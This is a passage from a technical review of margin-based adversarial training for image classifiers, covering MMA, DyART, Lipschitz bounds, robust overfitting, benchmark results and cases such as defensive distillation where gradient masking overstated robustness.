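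The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but can be far off for others. At the point (1.2, 0) inside the ellipse from the earlier sections, the estimate is 1.067, while the true distance is 0.721. With γ = 1, the penalty would be zero, so training would not push the boundary away from this point, although it is too close. The flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues found after adversarial training should make the estimate more accurate, but only if the scores also change at a steady rate toward the boundary.

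Elsayed and colleagues make a second approximation, treating the denominator as a constant when they calculate each update and recomputing it for the next one. The denominator contains a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to the weights would require second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. On MNIST, the approximation made little difference to accuracy. Training with it took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy.

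The shortcut of holding the denominator constant wastes part of each update, as an example with a single input number shows. Let the score difference be w(x − t), with w positive and x above t. The boundary is at t, so the distance is x − t. Raising w makes the score difference steeper but doesn't move the boundary. With the denominator held constant, though, raising w appears to increase the distance, so part of each update goes into raising w. The rest lowers t, which does move the boundary away from x.

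Elsayed and colleagues also apply the loss to hidden layers, with a layer's output in place of x. They wanted networks to learn well from few or mislabelled examples, as well as to resist attacks. But a distance in a hidden layer can change when d(x) does not. Doubling a layer's output and halving the next layer's weights doubles the hidden distance without changing the classifier.

### Max-Margin Adversarial training

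Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, introduced by Ding and colleagues, searches for the shortest successful perturbation of each image instead of using the straight-line estimate, and lowers the loss at the perturbed image. For an image x and network weights θ, let L(δ, θ) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class at x + δ. L is negative where the network is right and zero on the boundary.

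The simplest case has one input number, which the attacker increases, and one weight. The boundary lies at δ = d, and d depends on θ. Because L is zero on the boundary whatever θ is, L(d(θ), θ) never changes, and its derivative with respect to θ is zero:

(∂L/∂δ)(dd/dθ) + ∂L/∂θ = 0, so dd/dθ = −(∂L/∂θ)/(∂L/∂δ).

The loss L rises through zero at the boundary, so ∂L/∂δ is positive there (ignoring the case where it is zero). A change in θ that lowers L at the boundary point therefore increases the distance.

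For example, if L = 2δ − θ, then L is zero at δ = θ/2, so the distance is θ/2 and grows by ½ for each unit of θ. The formula gives the same rate, −(−1)/2 = ½. The corresponding proposition in the paper lacks the minus sign and would give −½. The last line of the proof drops the sign, though the equations before it give the right answer. The error doesn't affect the training method, because Ding and colleagues correctly conclude that the loss at the boundary point should go down.

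With many inputs and weights, the same reasoning gives

∇_θ d = −∇_θ L / ‖∇_x L‖_q,

with both gradients at the nearest boundary point. The ellipse offers a check. Replace the constant 1 in g(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂² with θ, so that raising θ makes the ellipse larger. Here L is −g, so ∂L/∂θ is −1. At the nearest boundary point, (1.6, 0.6), the gradient with respect to the input has length √2.08 ≈ 1.442, and the formula gives 1/1.442 ≈ 0.693. The exact distance from (1.2, 0) is √(θ − 0.48), and its slope at θ = 1 is also 0.693.

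This check works because a larger θ moves the boundary away at both of the nearest points, (1.6, 0.6) and (1.6, −0.6). If an update moved the boundary away only at (1.6, 0.6), d(x) would stay at 0.721. Ding and colleagues assume a single nearest point, which rules out such ties.

In practice, MMA has to approximate the shortest perturbation. It runs PGD, the iterative fixed-budget attack, and then locates the boundary by bisecting along the direction PGD found. It stores the resulting distance and uses it as PGD's perturbation size the next time it trains on the same image. If the distance is below a limit, d_max, the network trains on the boundary point, using cross-entropy. Misclassified images get ordinary training, since their distance is zero and the network must first learn to classify them correctly.

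Ding and colleagues found that training on boundary points alone made the loss so flat around each image that PGD struggled to find the boundary. They therefore added cross-entropy on the original images, weighted half as much as the loss on the boundary points.

The search can still miss the nearest boundary point, and lowering the loss where it ended may then leave a closer part of the boundary in place. The limit d_max can also be unattainable for some training images. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues tried L-infinity values up to 32/255 ≈ 0.125. This is above the ceiling of 0.106, so the closest pair of training images could not both have been that far from the boundary.

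### Why a fixed perturbation size can fail

Standard adversarial training chooses one perturbation size ε for all images and lowers the highest loss within that size. This can move the boundary closer to the image even as the loss falls. Suppose, again with one input number, that L is δ − 1 before an update and 0.5δ − 0.4 after it. At ε = 2, the loss falls from 1 to 0.6, but the boundary moves from δ = 1 to δ = 0.8. MMA would have used the loss at the old boundary point, δ = 1, where the update raises it from 0 to 0.1.

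Ding and colleagues prove a theorem about what such an update does guarantee. Let ρ be the highest loss within ε before the update, and consider the smallest perturbation that brings the loss up to ρ. If the update lowers the highest loss within ε, this perturbation cannot get smaller. How it relates to d(x) depends on ε:

- If ε equals d(x), then ρ is zero and the perturbation is the distance itself, so the distance cannot shrink.
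- If ε is below d(x), then ρ is at most zero and the update raises a lower bound on the distance, or at least does not reduce it.
- If ε is above d(x), the same is true of an upper bound.

The example is of the last kind, with ρ = 1. The perturbation needed to reach a loss of 1 grows from 2 to 2.8, but the distance to the decision boundary shrinks.

A small ε does not guarantee a larger distance either. If L changes from δ − 1 to 2δ − 1.6 with ε = 0.5, the loss at ε falls from −0.5 to −0.6 and the lower bound on the distance rises from 0.5 to 0.55, but the distance itself drops from 1 to 0.8. It cannot drop below 0.55, whereas a large ε gives no such lower bound. These bounds also assume that the attack finds the highest loss within ε. PGD only estimates that loss, so the lower bound is not guaranteed to hold in practice.

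The theorem suggests starting with a small ε and increasing it during training, so that ε stays below more of the distances. Ding and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 and were able to train a network at ε = 24/255, where training with a fixed ε had failed.

Another option is to choose ε separately for each image. Nie, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training*, train on points that are close to the boundary but have not crossed it. They argue that training with a large perturbation on an image near the boundary distorts the boundary and makes the network less accurate. A second, small network learns by reinforcement learning how far to move each image, which takes fewer steps than bisection. However, each image is moved in only one direction, given by the signs of the gradient. If the boundary is closer in another direction, the chosen ε may be larger than d(x).

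*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation that a lower loss need not mean a larger margin. Before each update, it takes three small trial steps: one to lower the loss on the original images, one to lower it on adversarial images, and one to lower it on adversarial images after a harmful change to the weights. It measures how each step changes the logit margin on the adversarial images, undoes the step, and combines the three according to the results. The combination usually subtracts the step for the original images, which ordinary weighted losses never do.

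ExGrad directly measures an update's effect on the logit margin at a fixed perturbation size, rather than on the input distance. In the first example above, the logit margin at δ = 2 improves from −1 to −0.6 while the boundary moves closer, so that update would also count as an improvement under ExGrad.

### DyART and conflicting movements

The classifier uses the same weights for every image, so an update that moves the boundary away from one image can move it towards another. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* measures how often this happens by calculating the speed at which the boundary moves away from each image. This speed is the gradient of the distance multiplied by the change in the weights. A negative speed means the boundary is approaching the image.

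They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with standard and one with adversarial training, and calculated the boundary's speeds for one further step of adversarial training at ε = 8/255. Among the images with a distance below 8/255, the boundary was moving towards 28.8% of them in the first network and 29.4% in the second, even though the step was training on those images. They used FAB with 100 iterations to find the boundary points and discarded those that failed checks for being a local minimum. The speeds therefore describe the nearest part of the boundary that FAB found, which may not be the nearest overall.

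The paper's own training method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), gives priority to images with small distances. Each image with distance R has the cost

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R is below a cut-off r₀, and 0 otherwise.

DyART's loss falls as the distance R from an image to the boundary grows, and it falls fastest at small R. Suppose two images with different labels lie at 0 and 1 on a line, with the boundary at 0.3, so their distances are 0.3 and 0.7. The distances add up to 1 wherever the boundary lies between the images, so maximising their average does not move it. A large-margin penalty with a target above 0.7 does not move it either, because it pushes equally hard from both sides. With α = 3 and no cut-off, DyART's loss pushes the boundary away from the nearer image 3.3 times as hard as from the farther one, so the boundary moves towards the middle.

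The published settings make this priority much weaker. For CIFAR-10, α is 3 and r₀ is 16/255. If R is on the same scale as r₀, the push at a distance of zero is only 1.2 times as strong as the push just below the cut-off. For Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the ratio is 1.9. Much of the priority must therefore come from the cut-off, which excludes distant images from the push. DyART still reduced the conflict. In the network with standard training, the share of the closest images that the boundary was approaching fell from 29.2% to 15.3%.

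To lower the cost, DyART uses the gradient of the distance from the previous subsection. Written with the logit margin φ, which is −L, it becomes

∇_θ h(R) = h′(R) ∇_θ φ / ‖∇_x φ‖_q,

where both gradients are at the nearest boundary point. The authors prove that this also holds in L-infinity, which Ding and colleagues' proposition does not cover because that norm has corners. MMA also leaves out the division by ‖∇_x φ‖_q. Suppose this norm is 1 at one image's boundary point and 4 at another's. The same rise in φ then moves the boundary four times as far for the first image, and DyART takes this into account.

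The proof requires the nearest boundary point to move smoothly as the weights change. But during training, the nearest point can jump to a different part of the boundary, or a piece of the boundary can vanish. The formula then describes only the part that the search had been following.

### The soft boundary

Finding the boundary point at every update is expensive. With K classes, each FAB iteration needs a gradient for every class to see which boundary is closest. DyART avoids this by replacing the highest wrong score with a smooth combination of all the wrong scores,

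(1/β) log Σ exp(β · wrong score),

so that one gradient is enough. This value is never below the highest wrong score and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1)/β. The soft boundary, where it equals the correct score, is therefore never farther from a correctly classified image than the real one.

For example, suppose the correct score is 2 and two wrong scores are 1.8 each. The logit margin is 0.2. The soft margin is 0.06 with β = 5, the value DyART uses. With β = 1 it is −0.49, so the image counts as misclassified even though the network classifies it correctly. MMA uses β = 1 when it searches for boundary points. With ten classes, its soft maximum of the wrong scores can exceed the highest wrong score by up to 2.2, compared with 0.44 for DyART.

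The exact distance to the soft boundary would be a lower bound on d(x), but DyART's estimate is not guaranteed to be one, because FAB may miss the nearest soft boundary point. The estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound either, since the network may still correctly classify the point FAB finds. Training allows FAB only 20 iterations, which makes the estimate rougher. In L-infinity, every entry that still affects the score at the nearest boundary point should have changed by the full amount, but hardly any of the points found in 20 iterations pass this test. During training, DyART skips the test and relies on two easier ones.

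DyART, like MMA, uses only cross-entropy on misclassified images. It therefore begins with ten epochs of standard training, so that most images are classified correctly before it starts pushing the boundary away. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) treats DyART as a more complicated version of the large-margin loss and adds its components to that loss step by step, beginning with the initial standard training and the exponential cost function. This should show which components are worth the extra computation.

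### Limiting how fast the scores can change

The methods so far increase an estimate of the distance. Others raise a proven lower bound on it by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the logit margin has Lipschitz constant K, an attacker needs a perturbation at least as large as the margin divided by K to reach the boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states this bound for L2. Training can then increase the logit margin while keeping K fixed.

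Dividing every score by the same number divides both the logit margin and the Lipschitz constant K by that number, so neither is very informative alone. *LiST* (2026) uses this relation to treat the temperature, which many training losses divide the scores by, as part of the Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz-margin training, which *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) traces to Tsuzuku and colleagues, instead adjusts each class margin in the loss to allow for a perturbation of a chosen size.

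The usual bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants, which can be too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and the next doubles the second. Each layer has constant 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together never stretch anything by more than 2. Using 4 instead of 2 halves the guaranteed distance to the boundary.

Ding and colleagues object that a limit on the whole network is often so strict that it reduces accuracy, while a limit only at the data points does too little to constrain the network around them. Designers of Lipschitz networks are working on the first problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of layers built to satisfy such limits, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to between one and two billion parameters.

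### Which images deserve the strongest push

A way to favour vulnerable images with less computation is to keep ordinary adversarial training but give those images more weight in the loss. GAIRAT, for example, bases the weight on how many attack steps it takes to change the predicted label, and MAIL bases it on the logit margin. Both measures are only proxies for the distance to the boundary. As the first section showed, the class with the second-highest score need not have the nearest boundary, so the logit margin can rank images in the wrong order of distance.

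When some classes have far more examples than others, training tends to favour the common ones. To counter this, *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets a different perturbation size for each class. For a simple two-class model, it derives the sizes at which the imbalance no longer shifts the boundary.

Perhaps the images closest to the boundary should not always get the strongest push. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, show that adversarial training already emphasises them. In their linear model, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class, apart from a factor for the size of the input. For examples at distances of 1 and 3 from the boundary, this probability is 0.27 and 0.05. An adversarial perturbation of size 1 raises these values to 0.50 and 0.12, so the gap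 between them grows from 0.22 to 0.38.

In real networks, Lee and colleagues rank images by difficulty, measured by how often the network misclassifies them during training. Difficulty is related to distance from the decision boundary but is not the same. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images. They conclude that the network was memorising those images, and that leaving some of them out makes it more robust.

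Such images can do harm because of the ceiling described at the start of this section. A cat photograph that the network has learned to call a dog keeps the boundary close to correctly labelled cats, as the previous section noted. The mislabelled photograph is probably very close to the boundary too, so DyART and similar methods push hard to move the boundary away from it. Each increase in its distance from the boundary lowers the ceiling for the correctly labelled cats nearby.

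An image of an unusual dog can be just as close to the boundary, and pushing the boundary away from it may be useful. Lee and colleagues found no practical way to choose the best cut-off for removing hard images, so they keep them all and set a lower target confidence for the labels of harder images.

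## What margin training achieved in experiments

Ding and colleagues tested whether Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training moves the boundary away from the training images. They trained one network with MMA and another with standard adversarial training at a fixed ε of 2.5. After every epoch, they used 1,000 steps of DDN to measure the L2 distances from 500 random CIFAR-10 training images to each network's boundary. Most distances started close to zero, and the average grew in both networks. At the end, 37.8% of the images were still less than 0.05 from the boundary under fixed-ε training, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Fixed-ε training also pushed the boundary more than 2.5 away from some images, so it helped images that were already fairly safe but did little for many others.

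DDN's distances are upper bounds, so the true shares of images within 0.05 of the boundary are at least 37.8% and 20.4%. The two shares would be equal only if DDN had missed a very close adversarial example for another 17% of images on the MMA network. The choice of ε matters more, because 2.5 is five times the usual L2 perturbation size for CIFAR-10, and Ding and colleagues' theorem gives no assurance for images whose distance is below ε. A smaller fixed ε might have left fewer images this close to the boundary. The counts may also include misclassified images, whose distance is zero by definition.

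Ding and colleagues measured robust accuracy on test images under L-infinity perturbations. At each perturbation size, they tried 320 perturbations on every image, ten from PGD runs against the network itself and 310 made against the other networks in the comparison. The last column below gives the mean distance in units of 1/255, calculated from the area under each network's curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, up to 32/255.

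| Training | Unperturbed | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε of 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 8.1 |
| Fixed ε of 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 8.8 |
| Fixed ε of 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.60% | 10.34% | 10.00% | – |
| ε rising to 24/255 | 58.36% | 49.05% | 41.13% | 23.76% | 8.3 |
| MMA, limit of 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 8.9 |
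| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 9.3 |

Training at a fixed ε of 24/255 failed. The network's accuracy was about 10% at every perturbation size, which is what a ten-class network would get by giving almost every image the same label.

MMA's mean distance is about 10% above that of training at 8/255, with nearly the same accuracy on unperturbed images. TRADES does better still, without measuring distances. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any change in the network's output when an image is perturbed. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so some of its lead may come from other differences.

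MMA's clearest advantage in these results is that its margin limit needs little tuning. Limits of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255 gave robust accuracies of 43.4%, 46.9% and 47.2% at 8/255, even though almost no image can reach a margin of 32/255. In training with a fixed ε, doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points and did not improve robust accuracy at 8/255.

### MMA under a stronger attack

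Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on about 50 published networks, including this MMA network. The MMA network's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 47.18% to 41.44%.

More computation alone would probably not have found this drop. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 50.12% of the images correctly classified, so it was weaker than Ding and colleagues' own tests. With a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, APGD left 50.26%. When it targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, only 41.74% were still correctly classified. Targeting particular classes also lowered FAB's result from 47.18% to 42.47%. For several hundred test images, the untargeted searches had missed an adversarial example within 8/255.

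Robust accuracy fell much less in L2, from 66.18% to 66.09% at ε = 0.5 for an MMA network trained in that norm. This gives some reassurance about the distances Ding and colleagues measured for the 500 training images, which were also in L2.

### DyART compared with other methods

To compare training methods fairly, *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each method and tested every network with AutoAttack. The table shows five of its eight methods on CIFAR-10. The mean distance is again in units of 1/255, but here distances above 16/255 count as 16/255 because the tests stop there.

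| Training | Unperturbed | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Mean distance, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% | 8.3 |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% | 8.6 |
| MMA | 83.22% | 64.42% | 44.02% | 13.78% | 7.3 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59% | 64.64% | 38.16% | 7.55% | 6.8 |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% | 8.6 |

MMA now does worse than ordinary adversarial training at every perturbation size, and GAIRAT does worse at every size above zero. DyART does better, but only by 1.5 percentage points at 8/255, and its capped mean distance is 3% larger.

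DyART leads TRADES by 0.4 points at a perturbation size of 8/255, or about 40 of the 10,000 test images, but trails it at 12/255 and 16/255. DyART is also 2.6 points more accurate on unperturbed images. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART had the highest accuracy of the four methods tested at every perturbation size, including 18.02% at 8/255 against 16.46% for adversarial training. Pushing the boundary away from the closest images seems to help, but the gain is small for a method that has to search for a boundary point at every update.

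### Which parts of DyART matter

Brooks and colleagues compared the large-margin loss with DyART step by step on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16, a smaller network than those in the original papers. They simplified the large-margin loss to consider only the highest-scoring wrong class. They tested each network at 8/255 with APGD-CE, the cross-entropy version of APGD, and with the full AutoAttack, which includes APGD-CE. For each method, the table shows the network with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE.

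| Training | Unperturbed | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With initial standard training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With initial standard training and exponential cost | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With distances from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With distances from FAB to the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
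| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

With initial standard training and an exponential cost, the large-margin loss gives 83.60% accuracy on unperturbed images and 49.26% under APGD-CE, where it far outperforms DyART. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy drops to 0.13%, while DyART's is less than a third of a percentage point lower than under APGD-CE.

AutoAttack found an adversarial example within 8/255 for almost every test image on the simpler network. Training had therefore made APGD-CE fail without moving the boundary beyond that distance, an effect called gradient masking. The boundary may still have moved, for example from 1/255 to 5/255, but a test at a single perturbation size can't show that.

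The large-margin loss can fall in this way because it estimates the distance from the score difference and its slope at the image. Suppose an image has one input number and the score difference after a change δ is 1 − δ. The boundary is at δ = 1, and the estimated distance is also 1. Suppose training then changes the score difference to 10 − δ − 9δ². The boundary is still at δ = 1, but the score difference at the image is now 10 and the slope there is unchanged, so the estimated distance rises to 10 and the loss falls substantially.

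A very large lead can also stop APGD-CE, because the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found this in a network that Atzmon and colleagues had trained with another margin method. APGD-CE left 79.67% of its images correctly classified, and AutoAttack left 40.22%. The same thing may have happened in the VGG-16 experiments. A simple check would be to divide the scores by a constant before the attack.

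Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART holds up because it calculates more accurately how the distance changes with the weights. This is plausible, since DyART takes that gradient at the boundary point it finds, so a larger lead at the image doesn't by itself lower the loss. They state this explanation as a finding in their conclusions, but the experiment doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. They never tested the large-margin loss with only the more accurate gradient added, and DyART combines that gradient with every other change in the table.

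One of their results also shows that this gradient is not enough. In their search over DyART's settings, the network with the highest accuracy on unperturbed images (84.89%) fell to 18.77% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. With some settings, DyART can therefore fail in the same way as the simpler losses.

Brooks and colleagues' other conclusions are weaker still. They recommend initial standard training and the exponential cost function, and find that measuring distances with FAB doesn't help. These conclusions are based on accuracy under APGD-CE, since nearly every variant scored zero under AutoAttack. A higher score under APGD-CE may only mean that a change made this one attack fail more often. Choosing networks by their APGD-CE accuracy makes the problem worse, because it favours networks on which APGD-CE fails for any reason. They also report no repeated runs.

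Ordinary adversarial training can also raise accuracy under an attack while reducing the measured distance. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured distances with DeepFool. Under an L-infinity PGD attack, the network adversarially trained in that norm classified 57% of the images correctly, compared with 7% for the network with standard training. The mean L-infinity distance was 0.0139 with adversarial training and 0.0227 without it.

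Both values are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the adversarially trained network has the closer boundary. But if 57% of the images really were farther than ε from the boundary, the mean distance would be at least 0.57ε, so ε could not exceed about 0.024, or 6/255. If ε was the usual 8/255, PGD must have missed some adversarial examples. In other networks, the measured distance grew a great deal. For example, adversarial training in L2 raised the mean L2 distance of a ResNet-50 from 0.17 to 1.37.

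### From training images to test images

Moving the boundary away from training images is useful only if the boundary also moves away from new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point, adversarial training moves it closer to new images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets. The table gives accuracy on test images under PGD.

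| Dataset and norm | ε | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L-infinity | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In standard training, by contrast, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving or levels off. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images, but none worked better than stopping early. One can decide when to stop by setting aside some training images and attacking them after each epoch. With 1,000 such images, a smaller CIFAR-10 network ended with a robust accuracy of 53.1%, close to its best of 53.3%.

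Widening a network raised both its best and its final robust accuracy, but a large gap between the two remained, so robust overfitting persisted. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images and labelling them with a standard classifier helped more. Combined with early stopping, this raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

Early stopping also affects comparisons between training methods. TRADES had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6%, which looked like a large improvement over adversarial training. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack by stopping ordinary adversarial training at its best epoch. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. A method can therefore seem better only because researchers stopped it at a good epoch and trained the baseline for too long. The DyART comparison avoids this by stopping every method early.

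### The cost in accuracy

When a network loses ordinary accuracy, the distance of each newly misclassified image falls to zero. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured the loss of accuracy for 186 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the average difference in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard networks, in percentage points, and the two accuracies of the most robust network.

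| Dataset and ε | Against the same architecture | Against the best standard network | Most robust network: unperturbed | Most robust network: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | −7.9 | −12.0 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | −14.0 | −29.5 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | −8.5 | −17.9 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

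The comparison with the same architecture better isolates the accuracy lost to robust training, but it covers only the 90 networks for which Bunzel found an exact match. It may understate the loss, since some of the robust networks trained on extra images. The comparison with the best standard network includes differences in design, but it is more relevant to someone choosing a classifier.

Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images depends on how often attacks happen. The best standard CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% of unperturbed images right. If it gets every attacked image wrong, while the most robust network gets 75.28% of them right, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images, assuming their changes stay within 8/255.

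Part of the loss in accuracy may come from pushing the boundary farther than necessary. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, describe an earlier method, HAT, that limits these excess margins to recover some accuracy. They suggest that accuracy also suffers because each epoch fits the boundary to the latest adversarial examples and can undo earlier progress. In a two-dimensional example, the boundary after epoch 116 made new mistakes on adversarial examples from epoch 115. MemLoss therefore continues to train on adversarial examples from previous epochs.

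### The highest robust accuracies so far

The 75.28% in the table was the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when Bunzel published in July 2026. It means that about three quarters of the test images have a measured distance above 8/255. Robust accuracy on this test was much lower in 2020, when Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues and 59.53% for the best network they tested, which had used extra data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69%. *Auto-ART* (2026) still describes that result as state of the art, although the leaderboard has higher ones.

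The leading network in each row of the table uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's features after training. None of these records comes from a method that directly maximises the input distance. RobustBench's newest entry is from 2024, so the leaderboard could be missing stronger networks from 2025 and 2026.

Extra data explains much of the progress. The clearest example is DyART, because its architecture stayed the same. Adding images from a generative model to its training data raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 54.69% to 63.89%, and its ordinary accuracy from 85.55% to 93.69%. The 9.2-point gain in robust accuracy is about six times DyART's lead over adversarial training without the extra images. More data also reduced the loss in ordinary accuracy, which fits Yang and colleagues' view that the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and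 robust.

Size probably helps too, as Rice and colleagues found when they varied only the width of a network. The current CIFAR-10 record holder, a WideResNet-94-16, is much deeper and wider than the WideResNet-28-10 in the DyART experiments. It was also trained and modified differently, so the 11 points between 63.89% and 75.28% don't measure the effect of size alone. On ImageNet, 29 of the 30 robust networks used no additional training data, so the gains there must have come from architecture and training.

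## Cases in which the measured distance was too large

The robust accuracies in the previous section are based on images that an attack failed to break, so they are only as reliable as the attack. With many published defences, images seemed far from the boundary until a better attack showed that it was closer. Gradient masking had often kept the first attack from finding the nearby boundary, as in Brooks and colleagues' recent ablation. In several older cases, critics identified exactly why the first attack had failed.

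### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues introduced this defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They train one network, dividing its scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. They then train a second network, also at temperature T, to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They set T back to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

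"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation with an attack that changes a small number of pixels by a large amount, up to a limit of 112 pixels. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The paper also reported that the average share of input values an attacker had to change on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08%, which is very close to the attack's limit of 14.29% (112 of 784 pixels). The average may therefore mostly reflect that limit rather than the distance to the boundary.

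The defence works by inflating the scores. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns scores about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 they stay that large. With two classes and a logit margin of m, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + eᵐ). This is 0.0067 for m = 5 and about 10⁻²¹⁷ for m = 500, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The softmax is then said to be saturated, and an attack that follows the gradient of the loss has no direction to follow. However, multiplying every score by 100 changes no label, so the decision boundary does not move.

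Papernot and colleagues took the shrinking gradients as a sign that the network was less sensitive. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) added that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, but this was weak support because that method needs the gradient of the same saturated loss.

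Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired the original attack, mainly by dividing the scores by T before computing the gradient. On a distilled network, the repaired attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. The result removes the evidence that distillation had pushed the boundary away from the data, though it doesn't prove that distillation brought the boundary closer.

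Carlini and Wagner also found that using the raw scores is not enough by itself. The pixel attack, as first published, used them but gave equal weight to every change in a score, even when that score was far too low to affect the answer. Larger scores made this problem worse. Their later attacks, which used the logit margin, succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

A label-only attack avoids the problem because it doesn't use the scores. Brendel and colleagues ran their Boundary Attack on standard and distilled networks. The last column converts their metric, a scaled squared distance, to an ordinary L2 distance.

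| Network | Fast gradient sign: score | Boundary Attack: score | Boundary Attack: median L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 4.2 × 10⁻² | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.68 |
| MNIST, distilled | fails | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.81 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | fails | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.20 |

Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. This is convincing for MNIST, where the measured distance rises by 8%. On CIFAR-10 it rises by about 50%, so the boundary may have moved a little, or the attack may have stopped further from the minimum. Distillation certainly gave less protection than the failure of the gradient attack suggested. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

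### Seven defences with obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. All nine papers claimed that their defences withstood an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

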